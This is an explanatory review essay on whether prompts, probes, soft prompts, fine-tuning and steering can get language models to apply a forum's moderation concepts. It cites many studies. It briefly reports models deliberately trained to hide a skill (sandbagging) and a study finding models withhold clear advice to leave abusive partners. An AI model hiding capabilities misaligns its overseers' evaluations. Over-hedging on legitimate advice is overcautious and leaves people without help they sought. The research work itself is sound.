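These results are less discouraging than they seem for a forum that hopes to teach by example, because the examples carried the model's own labels. Such examples could clarify the model's reading of a definition, but they held no information about how people use the concept. A moderator's past decisions do show how people use it. In Casanova and colleagues' tests on irony and on telling opinions from facts, four examples with human labels raised accuracy by nearly 14 points.

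### Base models and GPT-5.6

Training for helpfulness and harmlessness might have made some concepts harder to convey. Casanova and colleagues raised this possibility for toxicity but could not test it. Spangher and colleagues compared seven models with their base versions, which lack that training. The trained versions scored 0.036 higher on the concepts already conveyed, 0.034 higher on those still improving and 0.008 higher on the 65 with low ceilings, though this last gain could be zero. The training therefore does not seem to have caused the low ceilings, but it did little to raise them. Only one pair passed every check that the base model was working properly on the whole set of concepts, and in that pair the base model scored slightly higher on all three groups.

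The frequency of a concept's name in a large collection of web text did not explain the results either, since it had almost no correlation with how capable a model had to be before its score rose.

Spangher and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, which is far above the 14 models on the capability index, but this experiment cannot show whether it has the same limit. None of the 65 concepts rose above the reference, which they present as evidence that the limit persists in stronger models. However, only one of 65 matched concepts from the other groups rose above it, and the typical score was 0.31 for both sets. The score also rewards agreement with weaker models, so a model that applies a definition more exactly than they do loses points. GPT-5.6 scored lower than the strongest of the 14 models on the planted rules, although it applied them more accurately.

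### Texts that do not contain the concept

Forty-one of the 65 concepts concern humour, and Spangher and colleagues first tested these on short jokes from Reddit. A one-line joke can hardly show a persona developed over a career or a parody of a long-winded genre, so they repeated the reconstruction test on humour pieces of 250 to 1,500 words from the magazine McSweeney's.

With Qwen2.5-14B, only 17 of the 41 concepts had produced a measurable result on the jokes. Those 17 gained an average of 0.066 bits on the longer pieces, while matched concepts from the other groups did not improve. With Llama-70B, 36 of the 41 had produced a measurable result and the gain was similar, though the lead over the matched concepts was less certain. Parody, satire and absurdism improved most. Concepts that depend on an audience, such as whether a joke will spread online, did not improve.

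In Collins's terms, much of what looked like collective tacit knowledge may have been relational, since the models did better when the texts included what the concept refers to. The patients' forum should consider this before deciding that its moderators' judgement cannot be put into words. Some of their decisions may depend on the thread above a post, which the model does not see, and others on a member's history.

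### What optimisers leave out

The best form of instruction depended on the model. For 7-billion-parameter models, an explanation of how the concept works was best for 47% of concepts. For 70-billion-parameter models, a full package of name, definition, explanation and examples was best for 66%. A stronger model can also need fewer words. For "verbal economy" in jokes, an 8-billion-parameter model needed a definition to do as well as Llama-70B did with the name alone, and a 3-billion-parameter model needed the explanation too. This is one concept with wide margins of error, but it illustrates that how much a community has to spell out depends on what the model already knows.

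Prompt optimisers seldom add explanations of concepts to a prompt. Spangher and colleagues classified 203 revisions that GEPA had made to prompts for judging texts. About three-quarters mainly added scoring scales and output formats, and others added rules for edge cases. Hardly any defined or explained the concept being judged, except when it was obscure. Those prompts asked for scores, so GEPA may behave differently on a forum's decisions, especially if it receives the moderators' reasons. Still, three optimisers that stop at about 77% may have improved the procedure without trying a fuller explanation of what the moderators mean.

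### Whether people agree on the same concepts

If nobody can convey a concept in words, people given the same instructions should disagree about it too. Spangher and colleagues looked for published studies of how far people agree on each of the 65 concepts and found them for 37. Agreement was high for eight, moderate for 20 and low for nine. Three trained coders agreed closely on whether television scenes contained parody (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82), while three comedians barely agreed on which jokes were original (kappa of 0.19).

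If the limit is real, it therefore comes from these models and not from language. The high figures come almost entirely from trained coders using a fixed codebook of written instructions, so words plus training were often enough for people. The comparison is loose in places, however. For example, the study matched to the use of personal history in comedy measured whether people's posts disclosed their own medical conditions, and 28 of the 65 concepts had no matching study.

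Agreement between models does not guarantee agreement between people. Spangher and colleagues found human studies for 679 of the concepts that models already convey or are improving on, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them. One study of short stories accounts for over a third of those low results. Even so, models can reliably convey a concept such as "this joke gets laughs" to each other when people hardly agree on it. The experiments measured how well models convey concepts to each other, and none tested whether a model's labels match those of a living community. Two models could agree on a definition of "medical advice" that a forum's moderators would reject.

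The forum could also test its prompt on a person, by giving it to someone who has never used the forum and asking her to decide the held-out posts. If she comes close to the second moderator's 88%, the prompt is good enough for a person, and the difficulty is in the model. If she does little better than the model's 77%, the moderators have probably left something out, and she can tell them which posts puzzled her.

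### Recognising harm without advising action

A model can also have the community's concept and still not act on it as the community would. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave four inexpensive models 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers give relationship advice, with no instructions. He compared the models' replies with the highest-voted comments, using word lists to measure style.

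The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the community did, but they were much less likely to recommend leaving. Words for leaving made up 58% of the community's words for leaving or staying, compared with 20% to 40% of the models'. When a poster's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top comment began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model asked whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

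Uncertainty about the situation explains only part of this. On 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, the models' share of leaving words was still 39%, against 64% for the community. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments favoured leaving, the share was 87% in the top comments and between 34% and 57% for the models. Van Nuenen concludes that the models limit direct advice however clear the case is.

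Van Nuenen's figures do not quite support that. Between the full set of posts and the 153 clear ones, the models' average rose from about 30% to 46%, and the community's from 58% to 87%. Both rose by about half, so the models did respond to clearer cases. Van Nuenen also picked the 153 posts by the words about leaving in their comments, which guarantees a high figure for the community.

Van Nuenen tested very little prompting. On 500 posts, the models were told to respond as a commenter on the forum would. This closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in recommending that the poster leave. DeepSeek told one poster in capital letters to end the relationship, while GPT-4.1-nano still sympathised. The gap in giving permission, measured by phrases such as "you're allowed to", widened by 77%. The word list may explain part of that, because a blunt order to leave someone does not count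 as permission.

He takes the remaining gap as a sign that safety training suppresses such advice, while accepting that the models' training data or limited ability could also explain it. A prompt that only names the community in a single sentence cannot distinguish these explanations. The models were not given the community's rules, examples of its advice or an optimised prompt. Much of the advice they left out is easy to put into words. For example, one line could tell a model to advise leaving when a partner isolates or monitors the poster. If a model given that line still would not give the advice, the floor from withheld outputs that Mguni and colleagues describe would explain the failure without any appeal to tacit knowledge.

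Some of the community's habits would be harder to write down. Its members used therapy language heavily on some topics and hardly at all on others, while the models used it on almost every topic. When one poster asked about splitting rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed a ratio, and a model wrote about honouring boundaries. Showing a model when to use therapy language might take many examples. Van Nuenen does not argue that models should copy the community, which advises people to leave after hearing only one side, but a community that sets its own target may want a model to copy it.

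The patients' forum can check whether its model has a similar problem. For each post the model gets wrong, the moderators could first ask it whether the writer is describing her own treatment or advising others, then ask for a decision. If the model answers the first question correctly and still removes the post, it can draw the distinction, and the moderators should look at how the prompt connects that distinction to the decision, or at a provider's rule that overrides it. If the model gets the first question wrong however they phrase it, it may lack the distinction, though its answers alone cannot establish that.

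## What probes and training reveal about a model that prompts cannot steer

The patients' forum can't tell from its model's answers whether the model lacks a distinction or has it but fails to apply it. To find out, someone has to look inside the model or train it, and the forum's provider allows neither. Suppose a university laboratory repeats the forum's work on an open-weight model, and the best prompt again reaches only 77%. The laboratory can train a small classifier on the model's internal states, replace the text prompt with trained numbers, fine-tune the model, or alter its internal states while it runs. The results will apply directly to the open model, but only by analogy to the hosted one.

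### Training a linear probe

As a model processes a post, each of its layers produces a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token. A linear probe takes one of these vectors and predicts a label. To build one, the laboratory runs the model on the forum's 1,000 development posts, records the vector at the last token of each post in a chosen layer, and finds the weights w and constant b that make this formula as accurate as possible:

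P(remove) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded vector, w · h multiplies the matching entries of w and h and adds up the products, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's own weights do not change. The laboratory then scores the probe on the 1,000 held-out posts.

If the probe does well, the vectors must contain something that correlates with the moderators' decisions. But the probe was trained on 1,000 labels, and it may have learned to predict those decisions from information that has little to do with the distinction the moderators draw.

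### Controls for a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from ELMo's vectors. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

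| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

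Another check is to train the probe on fewer examples, since a general rule usually takes fewer to learn than a long list of exceptions. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to about 4,000 and 400. This made the part-of-speech probes more selective and lowered their accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell considerably on a second task, linking each word to the word it depends on.

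*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, objects that these tasks do not resemble language, because they give each word a fixed random tag while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one probe worst of those compared, while the paper's other tests ranked it best. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about a single probe than for ranking several.

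The forum would need a different control, because posts hardly ever repeat as words do. If each post had a random label, a probe would have nothing to memorise and would score about 50% on new posts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer if transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other signal. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

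In the forum's case, the likely shortcut is the topic. If the moderators remove most posts about drug interactions, a probe can do well by recognising that subject. The laboratory can shuffle the labels among posts on the same topic, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and count only how much better the real probe does. It should also check where the posts came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that when each category of example comes from a different dataset, a probe can separate the categories by vocabulary and formatting alone. The same could happen if the forum took its removed posts from a moderation log and its kept posts from the public pages.

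Another baseline for a probe is a classifier that only counts words. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested ways of detecting whether a passage contains a given concept. A linear probe on the internal states of two small Gemma models had an average AUROC of 0.940, and a word-counting classifier had 0.914. The passages were written by a model, and Wu and colleagues note that word counting exploits quirks of such text. But if word counting matched the probe on the forum's posts, the probe's score would be poor evidence that the model had the distinction.

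How much a probe can extract also depends on the target. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) uses four datasets of implicit hate speech to test models that turn text into vectors. It reports that on one of them, ToxiGen, a linear probe on the model NV-Embed came within two points of the same model after fine-tuning. On two others, a different fine-tuned model did better than the NV-Embed probe.

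A probe may score low because the distinction sits in another layer or at another token, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The laboratory should therefore try several layers and a small neural network, with the same controls. It should also record the vectors with the forum's best prompt in place, because the text before a post affects how the model represents it.

### A distinction that is present but unused

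A well-controlled probe shows that information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts an earlier method, amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information that a probe relies on and then watch the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, found that how well a probe does need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion can be as simple as

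h′ = h − (w · h) w

which removes the part of the vector that lies along w and leaves the rest. If the forum's model makes the same decisions afterwards, it was not relying on that direction.

A probe's accuracy can be a misleading guide to which of a model's internal states affect its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states for the parts of the image that showed objects with states from another image changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count accurately from those states, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

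*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and its findings seem close to the forum's problem. Linear probes identified which kind of system prompt was active with an average accuracy of 97.8%, against 21% by chance. Yet safety prompts left the overall arrangement of the model's internal states almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that models reliably register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A small shift in the right direction can change an answer, and a model's states can be expected to carry traces of the text it has just processed.

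### Soft prompts as a test of text prompts

Since a soft prompt can use any vectors and a text prompt only those that belong to tokens, every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt. So for prompts of the same length in the same position:

best soft prompt score ≥ best text prompt score

If the best possible soft prompt scored 79%, no text of that length could do better. But the laboratory has only the soft prompt that training found. Training adjusts the prompt's numbers in small steps that reduce the error on the examples, and it can end at a poor solution or one that suits only those examples. The best soft prompt therefore scores at least as high as the trained one, and the trained one's score is not a guaranteed upper limit for text.

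The most detailed recent test comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026). They used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and asked them to draw boxes around named objects in 20 specialised collections, including aerial photographs and medical scans. Each method had ten labelled images per collection. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects with well-placed boxes. All rows except the last two use Qwen3-VL-8B:

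| Method | All 20 | Aerial | Sports | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects | 10.8 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Prompt from GEPA | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| Prompt from DetPO, an optimiser for this task | 12.5 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Soft prompt of one to three vectors | 14.2 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Best LoRA fine-tuning | 14.2 | 20.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| Specialist detector, no further training | 17.3 | 31.2 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
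| Specialist detector, fine-tuned | 35.7 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 35.3 |

On average, the soft prompt beat the best text prompt by 1.7 points and equalled LoRA, although it trained only about 7,000 parameters and LoRA trained 175 million. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already had much of what it needed. The soft prompt scored higher than LoRA on sports, but LoRA scored more than twice as high on aerial images, so there the model could learn something that the prompts they tried did not draw out.

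The results also show that soft-prompt training easily goes wrong, so a single attempt that brings no gain is weak evidence that the method cannot help. Scores varied by 20% to 28% between runs with different random starting points. On nine of the collections, moving the trained vectors to a different place in the input lowered the average score from 12.4 to as little as 6.9, below the 8.9 that the model scored without them. On a separate test of rare objects, one vector raised the score from 22.4 to 25.7, but three vectors lowered it to 20.7. Training had started from vectors for blank spaces, which leave the prompt's meaning unchanged, so with three vectors it had moved the model away from a better solution. With Gemma-4-12B, the chosen settings gained an average of 11.0 points on the images used to select them but only 0.8 on the test images.

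A successful soft prompt does not guarantee that some text would work as well. The researchers had the model describe the training images with the soft prompt active, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. Used without the soft prompt, the instruction scored 12.5, the same as DetPO's prompt, while the soft prompts it came from scored 14.7. The same procedure without any soft prompt gave 12.2, so nearly all the instruction's benefit came from having the model write descriptions. A forum whose provider accepts only text might therefore miss much of the gain from a soft prompt.

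### The medical images

On the medical images, no prompt, soft prompt or LoRA run scored above 1.0, while the fine-tuned specialist reached 35.3. The researchers conclude that the general model lacked the necessary knowledge. They suggest that if a short series of soft-prompt runs leaves a task's score near the minimum, the problem is missing knowledge, not phrasing.

The specialist's results complicate this. Before training, it scored 0.4 on the medical images, about as badly as the general model, so it can hardly have known much about these scans. Training on ten images per collection raised its score to 35.3, probably because it was designed to locate objects and could learn quickly from very few examples. The general model may have lacked suitable representations of the images, or it may have had trouble turning them into accurate boxes. The failed LoRA runs don't show that the general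 model lacks the capacity, since ten images are too few to reveal what it could learn from thousands.

The rule is still useful for a first sorting of tasks. If text prompts, soft prompts and light training all score near zero on a task, more rewording is unlikely to help. The forum's 77% is far above zero, so the rule does not apply to it.

### Fine-tuning as a test of capacity

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a higher score after it can mean that training drew out an ability the model already had or added a new one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to hide a skill and found that training can recover an ability that prompts miss. However, training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing.

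The laboratory could fine-tune separate copies of the model on 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 of the forum's decisions to get some idea of whether training taught it the distinction or drew on an ability it already had. If the score jumps with 30 decisions and barely moves after that, the model probably had most of the ability already, because 30 decisions hold little information about how the moderators judge unusual cases. If the score climbs steadily, training is more likely to be teaching the distinction, and more decisions might raise the score further. The test is not decisive, since a model can also learn a simple new rule from a few examples.

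A second control is to fine-tune another copy on the same posts with the "keep" and "remove" labels shuffled. The copy can learn the answer format and the proportion of removals from these labels, but not which posts the moderators remove. The copy's accuracy on the held-out posts should fall toward 50%. If it rose instead, some of the gain from the real labels must come from the format or from a mistake such as test posts in the training data.

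Fine-tuning is also an imperfect measure of capacity, because a training run can fall short of what a prompt achieves, as GRPO did against GEPA. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models to include a concept in their answers, using 72 examples per concept, and every fine-tuning method they tried scored below prompting on average. A model that fails after fine-tuning may just need more data or better settings.

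The effects of fine-tuning sometimes extend well beyond the training examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of made-up choices in economic games, calculated from either a self-interested or a moral rule. The two models also differed in how they set prices and judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the pricing game, fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to whether the prompt encouraged competition or collusion. This stability would suit a community that wants consistent decisions. But without a comparison against a prompt that states the same rule, the result does not show that training was necessary.

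### Prompts against fine-tuning for communities

In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) compared the two methods on communities that react to the same events in opposite ways. They used Telegram posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and Twitter posts by American conservatives and liberals. Annotators sorted the posts by how each community handled evidence. For example, after murdered civilians were found in Bucha in 2022, many Russian bloggers treated the reports as staged, while many Ukrainian bloggers set out the physical evidence.

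To check that a model had picked up a community's way of reacting and was not repeating remembered reactions, Gerard and colleagues suppressed the parts of the model most associated with the event. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%. They then asked for reactions to anonymised reports of the event under six conditions:

- System prompt: a one-sentence role, such as a Russian military blogger with a pro-Russian perspective.
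- Prepended prompt: the same sentence in front of each input.
- Fine-tuned: training on the community's posts from before the event.
- Oracle: a model that kept its knowledge of the event.
- Cross-community: a model aligned with one side and scored against the other.
- Vanilla: a model with no alignment to either side.

A classifier sorted the replies into the same categories as the posts. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For Llama-3.1-8B and the Bucha reports, the results without knowledge of the event were:

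| Condition | Russian bloggers | Ukrainian bloggers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Prepended prompt | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cross-community | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Vanilla | 0.44 | 0.46 |

A one-sentence prompt achieved 89% of fine-tuning's improvement for the Russian bloggers and 97% for the Ukrainian ones. This favours prompting, and an optimised prompt might have closed the rest of the gap. Prompting also made the replies nearly as consistent as fine-tuning or full knowledge of the event did.

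The comparison has weaknesses that mostly make the prompts look better than they are. Gerard and colleagues tried several wordings and judged them partly by how closely they matched the human distributions for Bucha and a second event, which were also test events. The Russian scheme for Bucha had only three categories, one of them "none", so a model could match the human distribution without reproducing much of how these bloggers think. On the Russian bloggers, the fine-tuned models' lead over the system prompt was exactly 0.04 for all six models tested. This is surprising because repeated runs of the same model typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04, and it is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

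Evidence from opinion surveys favours training more clearly. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a collection of survey results 6.5 times larger than earlier ones, and fine-tuned models on it to predict the distribution of each group's answers. This reduced the Wasserstein distance from the human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best existing methods. The paper argues that pretraining text rarely pairs a group explicitly with its answers. If so, SubPOP supplied information the models lacked.

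The amount of data probably explains much of the difference from Steer-Bench, where most models did worse after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples per community than with prompting. The kind of target also matters. Most models were probably trained on enough text about the war in Ukraine to imitate its bloggers, but exact percentages for a particular group are facts that a prompt can supply only by stating them.

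### Activation steering

Activation steering tests whether a direction in the model's internal states affects its output. If adding a vector along that direction changes the output as expected, the direction has a causal role, which a probe alone can't establish.

AxBench compares steering with prompts and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. A language model gives each answer up to two points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero for anything gets 0. Averages for the two Gemma models:

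| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that edits internal states | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Usual steering vector, a difference between average states | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 |

The linear probe's direction had detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.940 but was almost useless for producing them. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal states down into many separate features that researchers can try to name. Steering with these features also did badly. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.7. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting rose to about 1.07 but LoReFT only to about 0.77.

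Two studies from 2026 revise this ranking. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named the autoencoder features using tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA's score but stayed below prompting. They kept only the best-matching pairs of features and tags, whereas a community has to start from its own concept and may find no feature for it.

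In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering to imitate a prompt. They found that a prompt changes the internal states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore calculates a strength for each token. Its best version scored higher than prompting on both the smaller Gemma (0.871 against 0.731) and the larger one (1.120 against 1.075), but on the smaller model the answers were less relevant to the user's request.

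On instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, results were mixed until they combined the two methods. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Steering at all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt and steering at one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

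Combining steering with the prompt gained between 7 and 24 points, but somewhat reduced coherence on three of the four models. These models could therefore follow many instructions that they had not followed with the prompt alone. The prompts were plain, unoptimised instructions, so better wording might have achieved part of the same gain.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar pattern in summaries written by 13 models. Steering controlled properties such as sentiment more strongly than prompts did on small models, and about equally on large ones. Strong steering also made the models invent facts and repeat words. Toxicity was an exception, probably because of safety training. On Llama 3B, neither a prompt nor moderate steering produced much of it, but the two together did. So a model can be capable of an output that prompts alone seem unable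 to elicit, as the floor from withheld outputs would predict.

For a yes-or-no decision, steering is more useful for diagnosing a problem than for fixing it. Adding a "remove" vector for every post would probably act much like lowering the threshold for removal, which corrects some errors and creates others. Even if steering succeeded, that would not show that prompts must fail. By theorem, prompts can't reproduce steered internal states, but they might still produce the same decisions.

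### Two readings of the forum's results

The laboratory's soft prompt, trained on the invented forum's 1,000 development decisions, matches 79% of the held-out decisions. Fine-tuning on the same 1,000 gives 86%. The soft prompt beats the best text prompt by two points, which is within the margin of error, while the fine-tuned model beats it by nine, which is well outside. The fine-tuned model nearly matches the second moderator, who reproduces 88% of past decisions. The model therefore has the capacity for this target, regardless of the probe's results.

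Suppose a linear probe on the original, frozen model scores 85%, well above the controls for topic and word counts. The model then represents the distinction, but the prompt doesn't get the model to use it. The laboratory can collect the posts that the probe gets right and the prompted model gets wrong, and ask the moderators what those posts have in common. The answer may be an unwritten rule that the probe could learn from the labels but that was missing from the prompt. If adding that rule to the prompt doesn't help, the laboratory can steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether its decisions change.

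Suppose instead that the probe scores 78%, and that other layers and a small neural network do no better. A representational ceiling is then the better explanation. The frozen model's internal states separate the posts about as well as its answers do, and fine-tuning probably reached 86% by building a distinction that was missing. The soft prompt's 79% is consistent with this. The laboratory can't rule out that a very different prompt would change how the model represents the posts, because it recorded the vectors under only one prompt. It can repeat the probe under a few others, including one with the moderators' reasons for several dozen past decisions. If the score stays near 78%, the moderators would do better to fine-tune an open model or find one whose states already separate the posts.
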